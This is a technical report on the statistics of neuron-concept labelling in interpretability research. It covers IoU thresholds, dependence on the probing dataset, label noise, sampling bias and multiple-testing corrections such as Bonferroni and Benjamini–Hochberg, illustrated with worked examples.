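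Counting units also differs from counting concepts. On another results page, MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, 166 units pass but match only 20 concepts, and at least 19 of the units detect grass. The two pages come from different training checkpoints, so they do not compare layers fairly, but they show that one layer can have more detectors than another and far fewer detected concepts. Bau and colleagues count concepts when they compare networks.

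Bau et al. and Zhou et al. both claim that networks keep their order when the cut-off changes, but neither paper gives counts at another cut-off alongside that claim. The order can change in principle. Suppose layer A has 50 units with an IoU of 0.05 and 10 with 0.20, while layer B has 30 units with 0.15. A leads by 60 detectors to 30 at a cut-off of 0.04, but B leads by 30 to 10 at 0.10.

*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies the same 0.5% and 0.04 thresholds to chest X-rays, with concepts that include eight pathologies marked by bounding boxes. The paper acknowledges that the cut-off affects the number of detectors, but argues that the comparison between models is what matters. That argument holds only if the order of the models also stays stable on X-rays when the cut-off changes, and Bau and colleagues' observation about Broden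 can't establish that.

One alternative is to use every cut-off at once. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) credits Losch and colleagues with a measure of this kind, the area under the inspectability curve. But an area doesn't show where two curves cross. The area under a curve of the number of detectors against the cut-off is the sum of the units' IoUs, which is 4.5 for both layer A and layer B.

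### What labels do weaker activations receive?

A strict threshold ignores most of a neuron's activity. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) also labelled the weaker activations. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five groups with K-Means, an algorithm that clusters nearby values. For each group, they searched for the label with the highest IoU, counting a position as active only if its activation fell between the group's lowest and highest values. Each label could combine up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT.

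The table shows their results on ADE20k, a labelled dataset, for the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, an image network trained to classify scenes. It uses this report's names for the scores. The last column comes from 128 randomly chosen neurons.

| Activations | Precision | Recall | IoU | Neurons with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 37% |
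| Range 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0% |
| Top 0.5%, up to three concepts | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 | – |
| Top 0.5%, one concept | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |

IoU is highest in the range of weakest activations, where the labels are least informative. Most of these labels are unions such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recur across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, all five ranges received labels of this kind. They therefore call these default labels, meaning the labels the search returns when activations are random, and they call the ranges that receive them unspecialized.

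The ceiling helps explain the high scores. Three average colours together cover about 27% of the pixels, so their union can have a high IoU with any range that covers a large area. The ceiling also makes the method's average IoU over the five ranges misleading. That average is 0.15, nearly double the 0.08 for the top 0.5%, but La Rosa and colleagues point out that the two weakest ranges account for much of it.

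Neurons seem to get default labels for activations near zero, whatever the rank of those activations. In ResNet18, the ReLU function replaces negative outputs with zero, so the values nearest zero are in range 1. La Rosa and colleagues also tested a DenseNet161 layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative and the values nearest zero are in the middle. In that layer, 95% of neurons had default labels in range 3, compared with only 5% in range 1 and 5% in range 5.

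In the ReLU layer, labels often become more specific as activations rise. For example, one neuron's labels describe streets in increasingly specific settings. Other neurons have unrelated labels in different activation ranges, such as one whose labels include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. The researchers judged that about 85% of 128 neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31% in an earlier study that examined only the strongest activations. They warn that this judgement is subjective. A neuron with five labels also has more opportunities for a mismatch than a neuron with one.

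The weaker activations do affect the network's output. Setting the activations in range 1 to zero changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and doing the same for each of the other ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. The ranges contain different numbers of activations, so these figures don't show whether a single strong activation has more effect than a single weak one.

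La Rosa and colleagues also lowered an ordinary threshold in steps, from the top 0.5% to the top 50%, for 100 neurons. Colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. They argue that concept size can't explain this, because colours and objects have similar average areas. However, the ceiling on a concept's score depends on its share of the whole dataset. All the pixels are split among eleven colours but hundreds of object classes, so a typical colour has a much larger share than a typical object. A looser threshold would therefore favour colours even if the neurons responded to the same things at every activation level. Their other argument is stronger. When they took equally large ranges from the bottom of the activations instead of the top, the mix of labels was different. Ranges of equal size have equal ceilings, so something other than the ceiling must cause that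 difference.

Dividing activations into ranges replaces one arbitrary choice with several. La Rosa and colleagues preferred K-Means to percentiles because percentiles can split the activations that belong to one concept. K-Means can also split them, because it uses only the activation values. If a neuron fired on every car and nothing else, and its activations were spread evenly over the five ranges, its IoU with "car" would be 0.20 in each. With more than five groups, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new.

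The fall in IoU from weak to strong activations doesn't depend on human labelling. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces human annotations with masks from a segmentation model that can mark any concept a user names. Across 512 neurons of a ResNet18 scene classifier, average IoU fell from 0.219 in the weakest activation range to 0.070 in the strongest with human masks, and from 0.212 to 0.079 with the model's masks. Even when users can name their own concepts, the highest scores are still in the range where the 2023 labels were least informative.

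### Zero or a percentile?

Zero is a natural threshold for a ReLU neuron, which then counts as active whenever its output is positive. Nobody has to choose a number, and the threshold stays the same when the dataset changes. The drawback is that weak activations count as much as strong ones.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports a neuron labelled "buffet" that, at a threshold of zero, was active on 83.6% of buffet images but also on 32.7% of other images. At the paper's higher thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60%, the neuron was active on 12.4%, 3.7% and 0.8% of other images. If buffets appeared in 100 of 10,000 photographs, a zero threshold would make the neuron active on about 84 photographs with a buffet and 3,239 without, a precision of 0.025. At the 60% threshold, it would be active on only about 82 photographs without a buffet. Even if it stayed active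 on all 84 photographs with one, precision would be about 0.5.

A percentile threshold makes every neuron active on the same share of inputs, so all neurons have the same maximum IoU with a given concept and are easier to compare. Adding a constant to a neuron's activations also doesn't change which inputs count as active, as it can with a zero threshold. But a percentile threshold assigns the same active share to a neuron that responds to 5% of inputs and one that responds to 0.1%.

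Percentile thresholds can fail for sparse-autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs. Suppose a feature is non-zero on only 20 of the 10,000 photographs and the researcher asks for the top 2%. The threshold is then the 200th highest activation, which is zero. If the researcher counts activations above the threshold, the feature is active on 20 photographs. If they count activations at or above it, the feature is active on all 10,000. For such a feature, it is better to count all activations above zero, provided that the paper reports how often the feature is active.

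### What threshold-free scores hide

Correlation, AUROC and AUPRC need no activation threshold, but each still gives some activations more weight than others.

AUROC can be high even when the strongest activations are unrelated to the concept, because it gives them so little weight. In the dog example, comparisons among the top 500 photographs make up only 3.4% of those that determine AUROC.

Correlation has the opposite problem, in that a single extreme activation can change it greatly. If a neuron outputs 1 on each of the 100 dog photographs and 0 on the other 9,900, its correlation with "dog" is 1. If one photograph without a dog instead produces an activation of 100, the correlation drops to 0.10, while AUROC is still 0.9999 and IoU with a zero threshold is still 0.99. Thresholding limits the influence of such extreme values.

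AUPRC is more sensitive to mistakes among the strongest activations, because a highly ranked photograph without a dog lowers precision at every later point on the curve. It is still an average, so a neuron with excellent precision at low recall can have the same AUPRC as one with moderate precision throughout.

These differences affect which label a neuron receives. Bykov and colleagues labelled a layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier twice, first by choosing the concept with the highest AUROC for each neuron, then the one with the highest IoU. Most of the labels chosen by AUROC had a low IoU, though higher than random labels. They consider this a limitation of IoU. They could be right, since a concept that covers a large area cannot reach a high IoU at a strict threshold. But the same result would appear if the concept raised activations in general while the strongest activations came from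 something else. Precision at a strict threshold would help tell the two cases apart.

### Choosing and reporting a threshold

The simplest safeguard is to fix the threshold before computing any score. A conventional value such as the top 0.5% is acceptable, even without a theoretical justification, because the researcher can't have picked it to suit the result. If the threshold needs tuning, researchers should tune it on separate data, because picking the best of several thresholds on the same data inflates the score. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned theirs on a separate set of neurons. A researcher with a single neuron can instead split the photographs, choosing the threshold on one half and computing the score on the other.

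Papers should also give the threshold as a raw activation when possible. In 2020, Bau and colleagues did this for their airplane unit, using a peak activation above 23.4 to distinguish airplanes from other objects. Anyone with the same network can apply that number to new images, whereas "the top 1%" corresponds to a different activation on each dataset.

A curve across thresholds is more informative than any one point. For a single neuron, researchers can report precision, recall and IoU at several active shares, perhaps from 0.1% to 10%, along with the concept's prevalence so that readers can work out the ceiling. For a layer, they can plot the number of detectors and the number of distinct concepts against the IoU cut-off. If one neuron's or layer's curve is above another's throughout, the comparison doesn't depend on the threshold. If the curves cross, the researchers have to say which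 part matters and why. For example, someone using the dog neuron as an alarm might care most about precision among its strongest activations, while someone trying to find every dog would look at recall when weaker activations are included.

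## What changes when the probing dataset changes?

A neuron's score can change greatly when only the probing dataset changes. The simplest cause is a difference in prevalence. The dog neuron was active on 60% of the photographs with a dog and on 1.41% of those without one (140 of 9,900). Suppose the raw activation threshold and both rates stay the same, but in another set of 10,000, more or fewer photographs contain a dog.

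| Prevalence | Active, with a dog | Active, no dog | Precision | IoU | Correlation, binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 141 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 60 | 140 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 71 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The neuron treats dogs and everything else the same way in all three rows, yet its IoU in the last row is about fifteen times that in the first. Write r for recall, f for the share of dogless photographs that activate the neuron, and p for prevalence. Then

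IoU = r × p / (p + f × (1 − p))

When dogs are rare, most of IoU's denominator consists of dogless photographs that activate the neuron. Only a small share of dogless photographs do so, but there are many dogless photographs. As dogs become common, IoU approaches the recall of 0.60. The binarised correlation also depends on prevalence, because it equals (r − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))), where q is the share of all photographs that activate the neuron.

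AUROC doesn't change if the dataset has ten times as many dog photographs of the same kind. There are ten times as many pairs to compare, and the dog photograph has the higher activation in the same share of them. Recall and the balanced accuracy defined earlier are also stable, because they use rates calculated separately for photographs with and without a dog. But all of these scores can change if the kind of photograph changes. If the new dogless photographs showed wolves and foxes instead of buildings, the neuron would probably respond to more of them and AUROC would fall.

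A percentile threshold would change the result again. If the researcher reset the threshold to the top 2% in the dataset where half the photographs show dogs, IoU could be at most 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04, compared with 0.59 at the old threshold.

IoUs from datasets with different prevalence are therefore not comparable. To compare them, a researcher can put each neuron's r and f into the formula with a single agreed prevalence. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar adjustment, normalised average precision, which is AUPRC with each precision recalculated for a fixed prevalence. The paper sets that prevalence to 1/365 to compare how easily a classifier learns Broden's concepts and 365 scene classes. At that prevalence, the dog neuron's precision and IoU would both be about 0.10. The adjustment assumes that r and f are the same in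 both datasets, which is often untrue.

### Two sets of photographs, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how much the labels depend on the dataset. They applied Network Dissection to the second-to-last layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier, once with 19,733 photographs from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, another of the collections in Broden. For 123 neurons, the label had an IoU above 0.04 in both datasets. About half of these neurons had very different labels in the two datasets (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix).

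| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The "bus" label for neuron 257 has an IoU of 0.279, about as high as the best examples on the Network Dissection project page, so a reader with only one of these datasets would have no reason to doubt the label.

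Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the two datasets explain the results. Dogs have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal but only 0.5% in ADE20k. With the rates in the worked example, a dog neuron would have an IoU of 0.54 in Pascal and 0.16 in ADE20k, so "dog" could be its best label in Pascal but not in ADE20k. The photographs also differ in what they show. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room.

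Another possible explanation is that the neurons respond to several things, and each dataset reveals a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this because only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels. But this check can miss neurons that respond to both concepts. Suppose a neuron responds equally to pool tables and horses, and horses cover almost none of the pixels in ADE20k. Its IoU with "horse" would be low there even if it responded to every horse. The two datasets also have different lists of concepts, and a neuron can't be labelled with a concept that isn't on the list. The experiment shows that labels change with the dataset, but doesn't separate these causes.

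The direction found for a concept also changes with the dataset. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each of the two datasets to detect the concept from the layer's activations. The classifiers worked reasonably well, with a mean AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than the changed labels. Cosine similarity compares the classifiers' weights, and classifiers with very different weights can still make similar predictions when neurons' activations are correlated.

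Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing datasets that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest running the network on the probing images and retraining only its last layer to reproduce its predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the scene classifier's predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with photographs from the same collection as its training data, the figure was 89.3%. The match also depends on dataset size, because a smaller dataset gives the last layer fewer examples to learn from, and Pascal has about half as many photographs as ADE20k.

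### When the right concept has no label

A labelling method can only choose concepts that are labelled in the probing dataset. Bykov and colleagues give an example from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Their method gives each neuron the concept with the highest AUROC. They first ran it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and it labelled neuron 154 in the network's last pooling layer "African chameleon".

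Earlier studies had found that ImageNet classifiers respond to Chinese watermarks, which ImageNet has no label for. Bykov and colleagues therefore printed random Chinese text over 50 ImageNet photographs and random Latin text over another 50. They added these images and the two new concepts to the dataset and reran the method. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. The new images were only 0.2% of the enlarged dataset, and the network was the same.

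The new label also helps explain the network's behaviour. Neuron 154 and a neuron labelled "box" have two of the three largest weights for the class "carton". For a photograph of a carton with a watermark, a map of the regions that matter for neuron 154 highlights only the watermark, which no one would have expected from the chameleon label.

The original 50,000 photographs would not have revealed the mistake, because the method returns the best label available. Bykov and colleagues found the better label because they already suspected watermarks. The Latin text is a useful control, since a neuron that responded to any printed text would have a high AUROC for both scripts, but they don't report the AUROC for Latin text. The neuron could also be responding to a feature of Chinese characters, such as dense strokes, that appears in other images too.

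### One BERT neuron in four collections of text

The same problem arises when people look at a neuron's strongest inputs and name what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the language model BERT with sentences from four sources:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia
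- 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia in general
- 198,085 sentences from online novels.

They took one vector of 768 numbers per sentence from BERT's last layer and treated each number as a neuron's activation. In the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, the top sentences described characters pulling objects out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each collection alone suggests a simple concept, but the three concepts have nothing obvious in common.

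To find out how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a random neuron, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction, and some contained random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

| Sentences | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did |
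|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns are mostly real, since people saw far fewer in random sentences. But the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The sample is small, and its exact size is unclear. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe it as 25 neurons, but their counts for the four collections add up to 25, so it may be 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons.

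Random directions had patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern isn't evidence that a neuron has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the few sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with a shared topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, and a linear classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. Changing the collection therefore puts a different group of neighbours at the far end of the direction.

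Some patterns hold across collections. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In any single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% if the order of the groups were random. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. Most of the trends in any one collection therefore did not hold in all the others, though 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once.

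Oikarinen and colleagues see another cause in the use of only the strongest inputs, which amounts to measuring precision alone and so doesn't penalise a label that is too broad. Reporting raw activations would also help, because every collection has ten strongest sentences, even if none of them activates the neuron much. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten activations from one collection were higher than all ten from the other, which a list of sentences without numbers wouldn't show.

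### Concepts that occur together

Neuron 435 in the scene classifier was labelled "runway" when probed with ADE20k and "airplane" when probed with Pascal. Photographs of airplanes often show runways, and even more often show sky, so a neuron that responds to one of these can score well on another.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 photographs show sky, 100 show an airplane, and 95 show both. One neuron responds to sky but not to airplanes, and is active on 80% of the photographs with sky and 1% of the others.

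| | Airplane | No airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | active on 76 of 95 (80%) | active on 1,524 of 1,905 (80%) |
| No sky | active on 0 of 5 (0%) | active on 80 of 7,995 (1%) |

For "airplane", the neuron has a recall of 0.76 and an IoU of 76 / 1,704 = 0.045, just above Network Dissection's cut-off. Its AUROC is about 0.80 if pairs on the same side of the threshold get half credit. Its IoU for "sky" is 0.77, so "sky" would be its best match if the dataset labelled sky, but without that label the best match could be "airplane".

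A researcher can test for this by holding the second concept fixed. Among photographs with sky, the neuron is active on 80% of those with an airplane and 80% of those without, so airplanes make no difference. Sky makes a large difference whether or not there is an airplane. The same test works with any score. For example, the AUROC for "airplane" would be 0.5 here if computed on the sky photographs alone.

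With correlation, three numbers are enough for the test. The neuron's binarised correlation is 0.159 with "airplane" and 0.845 with "sky", and the two labels correlate at 0.188 with each other. If the neuron is related to airplanes only through sky, its correlation with "airplane" should equal the product of the other two correlations, and 0.845 × 0.188 is 0.159. The partial correlation between the neuron and "airplane", which measures what remains after allowing for sky, is therefore zero.

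Conditioning requires examples of every combination of the concepts. Only five photographs here show an airplane without sky, which is too few to tell how the neuron responds to airplanes in hangars. If there were none, the data couldn't distinguish "airplane" from "airplane in the sky". The researcher would have to find or make such photographs, as Bykov and colleagues did with watermarks. Conditioning also works only for concepts that someone has thought of and labelled.

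### Missing labels, wrong labels and altered images

When a concept is rare, wrongly labelling a small share of the other photographs as showing it can lower a neuron's scores more than missing a larger share of the real examples. If labellers overlook 10 of the 100 dogs at random, the dog neuron's IoU falls on average from 0.25 to 0.23. If they instead find every dog but also label 1% of the 9,900 dogless photographs as showing one, they add 99 wrong labels. This has almost the same effect as doubling the labels did in the extra-labels test, where IoU fell to 0.18. With these labels, even a neuron that ranked every real dog first would have an AUROC of only about 0.75.

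These calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to the neuron, which is often false. Labellers tend to miss small or partly hidden dogs, and a neuron may miss them too. Those dogs are then left out when recall is calculated, so the neuron's recall looks higher than it is. Errors can also come from merging datasets. When two datasets have unrelated concepts, Bykov and colleagues mark every concept from one as absent in the other. That is safe for flowers and faces, but with watermarks, any original photograph that already had one would be labelled as having none.

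Oikarinen and colleagues expect crowd workers' ratings of a whole dataset to be noisy when most inputs lack the concept. The worked example shows how noisy the ratings would be if raters recognised 90% of dogs but also reported a dog in 5% of the photographs without one.

| Photographs | Dogs | Dogs reported |
|---|---|---|
| 200 active | 60 | 54 + 7 = 61 |
| 9,800 inactive | 40 | 36 + 488 = 524 |

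Precision hardly changes, at 61 / 200 = 0.31. Measured recall is 61 / 585 = 0.10 instead of 0.60, because among the photographs that leave the neuron inactive, mistaken reports of dogs far outnumber actual dogs. Taking the majority of three raters with independent errors would raise measured recall only to 0.35.

If the raters' error rates are known, the count can be corrected. Let Y be the number of reported dogs among n photographs, s the share of dogs that raters recognise, and e the share of dogless photographs in which they report one. Then

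estimated dogs = (Y − e × n) / (s − e)

For the inactive photographs this gives (524 − 490) / 0.85 = 40, the right answer. But the correction is sensitive to e. A researcher who believed e was 4.5% instead of 5% would estimate 97 dogs. To measure e well enough, the raters would have to judge many photographs whose content is already known.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a single rating is correct. When a rater reports a dog, the report is right in 54 of 61 cases (89%) among the active photographs but in only 36 of 524 (7%) among the inactive ones, because dogs are much rarer there. A "yes" should therefore count for less where the concept is unlikely, and such photographs need more raters. A separate image model can estimate how likely a dog is. Using the neuron's own activations for this would be circular, because it would favour labels that agree with the neuron.

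The images can be corrupted as well as the labels. Blur or compression can lower a neuron's activations even though the photograph still shows a dog and is still labelled "dog". Someone can also add images to change a neuron's label deliberately. Suppose the dog neuron is active on 20 of 100 photographs with a cat, which gives an IoU of 0.07 for "cat". Adding 49 images that are labelled "cat" and strongly activate the neuron, perhaps because of some hidden pattern, raises the IoU for "cat" to 0.210 and lowers the IoU for "dog" to 0.208. The neuron's label would then change from "dog" to "cat", even though the added images make up less than 0.5% of the dataset.

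### Samples with too many strong activations

Labelling a whole dataset is expensive, so researchers often label a sample. In language-model studies, the sample is often half inputs that strongly activate the neuron and half inputs chosen at random, a method called top-and-random sampling. Bills and colleagues used it in 2023 to score explanations of language-model neurons. Given an explanation, a second language model predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Later studies of sparse-autoencoder features also used such samples.

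The sampling changes the prevalence of the concept from perhaps 1% to about half, which alone tends to raise correlation. It also hides the mistakes of a label that is too broad. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 photographs includes 500 of animals, 100 of which show dogs, and a neuron is active on exactly the dog photographs. If the proposed label is "animal", the binarised correlation over the whole dataset is 0.44, because the neuron is inactive on 400 of the animal photographs. A sample of 25 dog photographs and 25 random ones will typically include only about one animal that isn't a dog. With one such mistake, the correlation is 0.96.

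Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect with their extra-labels test. They sampled 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. Correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons on the full data but for only 60.3% with this sampling. On the units with known concepts, correlation's average result dropped from 0.877 to 0.661, below that of precision.

Their simulated neurons show why. Each neuron is active on exactly the inputs with the concept, so only the extra labels are wrong, and they fall on inputs where the neuron is inactive. The score can drop only if the random half of the sample includes at least one of these mislabelled inputs. If the concept's prevalence is p, doubling the labels mislabels a share p of all inputs, and the chance that the random half includes at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^25. This formula gives values close to those Oikarinen and colleagues found in 1,000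 simulations at each prevalence.

| Prevalence | Formula | Simulations in which correlation fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

When a concept appears in 1% of inputs, the correct label and one twice as broad have the same correlation with the neuron in nearly four out of five samples.

The same weakness could explain a result from language models. Huang and colleagues found relatively low F1 scores for explanations that had very high correlations in the work of Bills and colleagues. The precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.64 given earlier correspond to an F1 of about 0.56. F1 falls when a label is too broad, and Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling.

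Oikarinen and colleagues note that sampling many strong activations can pass the extra-labels test if the calculation corrects for the sampling, usually by weighting each input by the number of inputs it represents. Suppose the researcher labels all 200 active photographs in the dog example and 1,000 of the 9,800 inactive ones, and finds 60 dogs in the first group and 4 in the second. Without weights, recall would be 60 / 64 = 0.94. With weights, each labelled inactive photograph represents 9.8, so the 4 dogs represent about 39, and recall is 60 / 99 = 0.61. This is close to the true 0.60 and requires 1,200 labels instead of 10,000.

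The recall estimate is uncertain because it relies on only 4 dogs found in the sample. Another sample might contain 2 dogs or 6, which would give a recall of 0.75 or 0.51. The researcher can reduce this uncertainty by choosing the inactive photographs more carefully. Suppose a separate image model flags 300 of them as possible dogs, and these include 36 of the 40 missed dogs. She labels all 300, plus 700 of the other 9,500, and weights the second group by 9,500 / 700. With the same number of labels, the standard error of the estimated number of missed dogs falls from about 19 to about 7. The image model doesn't have to be accurate, because people still supply the labels and the weights correct for how the photographs were chosen. As long as every photograph has some chance of selection, a poor model only makes the estimate less precise.

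## How many matches arise by chance when thousands of pairs are searched?

Most studies search many neurons and concepts for matches, whereas the dog example fixed one of each in advance. Suppose the dog neuron belongs to a layer of 512 neurons, and the researcher has labels for 1,000 concepts on the same 10,000 photographs. She then has 512 × 1,000 = 512,000 neuron–concept pairs to score.

For each pair she can compute a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high if the neuron and the concept were unrelated. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, for unrelated pairs, the probability that it is at or below any number c is at most c. At the usual threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of unrelated pairs therefore pass. If no neuron in the layer were related to any concept, about 25,600 pairs would pass, or 50 concepts per neuron. If the tests were independent, a given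 neuron would match none of the 1,000 concepts with probability 0.95^1000, about 5 × 10⁻²³, so every neuron would almost certainly get at least one "significant" label.

Correlation between neurons makes the number of chance matches vary more from one dataset to the next, but it doesn't change the average of 25,600, because expected counts add up whether or not the tests are independent.

Researchers in other fields faced this problem earlier. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) proposes screening directions in a network for concepts the way geneticists screen genes for links to disease. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scan study of a dead fish.

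### The largest correlation that chance produces

When a neuron and a concept are unrelated, their correlation over n inputs is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The probability that a normal variable lies more than t standard deviations from its mean shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among m pairs, the largest correlation should be near the point that one pair in m reaches, where e^(−t²/2) = 1/m. Solving for t gives √(2 ln m), so

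largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln(m) / n)

| Pairs searched | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 512,000 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Searching 512 times as many pairs raises the largest chance correlation by only 38%, whereas using a tenth as many inputs more than triples it. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) derives a more exact bound for m pairs and n inputs, √(1 − m^(−2/(n−2))), which never exceeds 1. For 1,000 pairs and 1,000 inputs, the bound is 0.117.

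Zhang's bound covers a single variable compared with m others. The others can depend on one another in any way, so nested concepts such as "dog" and "animal" cause no difficulty. But the single variable must be normally distributed, and most neurons' activations are not. A related law describes the largest correlation between any two of many variables. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence* (2014) proves that this law holds only if extreme values are rare enough.

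Sparse activations and rare concepts violate these conditions. Suppose a sparse-autoencoder feature is active on 20 of the 10,000 photographs and an unrelated concept is present in 20. They share 0.04 photographs on average, but sharing three gives a binarised correlation of 0.148, nearly three times the 0.05 in the table. The normal approximation puts the probability of a correlation that high below 10⁻⁴⁸, but the exact probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁶. If all 512,000 pairs were like this one, about four would reach 0.148 by chance.

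Geneticists have measured how badly ordinary tests fail in this situation. In *Type I error rates of rare single nucleotide variants are inflated*, Schwantes-An, Sung and colleagues (2016) tested 313,340 genetic variants from 1,943 people against simulated traits that had no genetic cause. The variants are analogous to concept labels, and the traits to neuron activations. For a skewed trait and variants that occurred only once in the sample, linear regression gave 8 times too many false positives at a threshold of 10⁻³ and more than 150 times too many at 10⁻⁵. The inflation is therefore worst at the strict thresholds that large searches need. When only one person carries a variant, the result depends on how extreme that person's trait value is, and a skewed trait has more extreme values than a normally distributed one.

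This inflation did not occur for normally distributed traits, or for the skewed trait after the researchers replaced its values with normal scores of the same rank. That remedy works less well for a sparse-autoencoder feature, because most of its activations are tied at zero. For binarised activations, Fisher's exact test avoids the normal approximation by calculating how often randomly placed labels would give at least the observed overlap, as in the example with three shared photographs.

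### Bonferroni: no false positives at all

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 512,000 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.05 / 512,000, or about 10⁻⁷. For a two-sided test under the normal approximation, the correlation then has to exceed 0.053, compared with 0.020 for a single test. The dog neuron passes, with a binarised correlation of 0.42 with "dog" and a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁰ from Fisher's exact test.

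The correction controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. This probability can't exceed the sum of the false-positive probabilities of the individual tests, which is at most 512,000 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.05. The bound holds even if the tests aren't independent, so it also applies to correlated neurons and nested concepts.

When the tests are correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary, but it may be only slightly so. For example, if the 512,000 tests were equivalent to only 51,200 independent ones, the ideal cut-off for the correlation would be 0.049 instead of 0.053.

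The correction makes matches especially hard to detect for rare concepts. If a concept appears in four photographs and the neuron is active on 200 of 10,000, even a perfect overlap has an exact p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is too high to pass the corrected threshold. The concept has to appear in at least five. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* describes simulations in which the family-wise error rate fell to exactly zero, because the Bonferroni threshold was below the smallest possible p-value and nothing could pass. The researcher can leave out concepts that are too rare to pass and divide the significance level by the smaller number of remaining tests. This is legitimate as long as she chooses which concepts to leave out by how many photographs have the label, without looking at which of those photographs activate the neuron.

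### Benjamini–Hochberg: a limited share of false positives

A researcher who wants a list of promising pairs may accept some false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. She picks a rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most j × q / m. She then declares the first j pairs significant.

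Suppose q is 0.05 and the procedure stops at j = 5,120. The threshold is then 5,120 × 0.05 / 512,000 = 0.0005, about 5,000 times the Bonferroni threshold. At most 512,000 × 0.0005 = 256 unrelated pairs should fall below it by chance, which is 5% of the 5,120 discoveries. Because the threshold rises with the number of discoveries, it is more lenient for layers with more real matches.

The guarantee applies to the whole list. If the researcher picks 20 of the 5,120 pairs because they look interesting, more than 5% of those 20 may be false. Hemerik describes other methods that bound the number of true findings in every subset at once, so the researcher can choose a subset after seeing the results.

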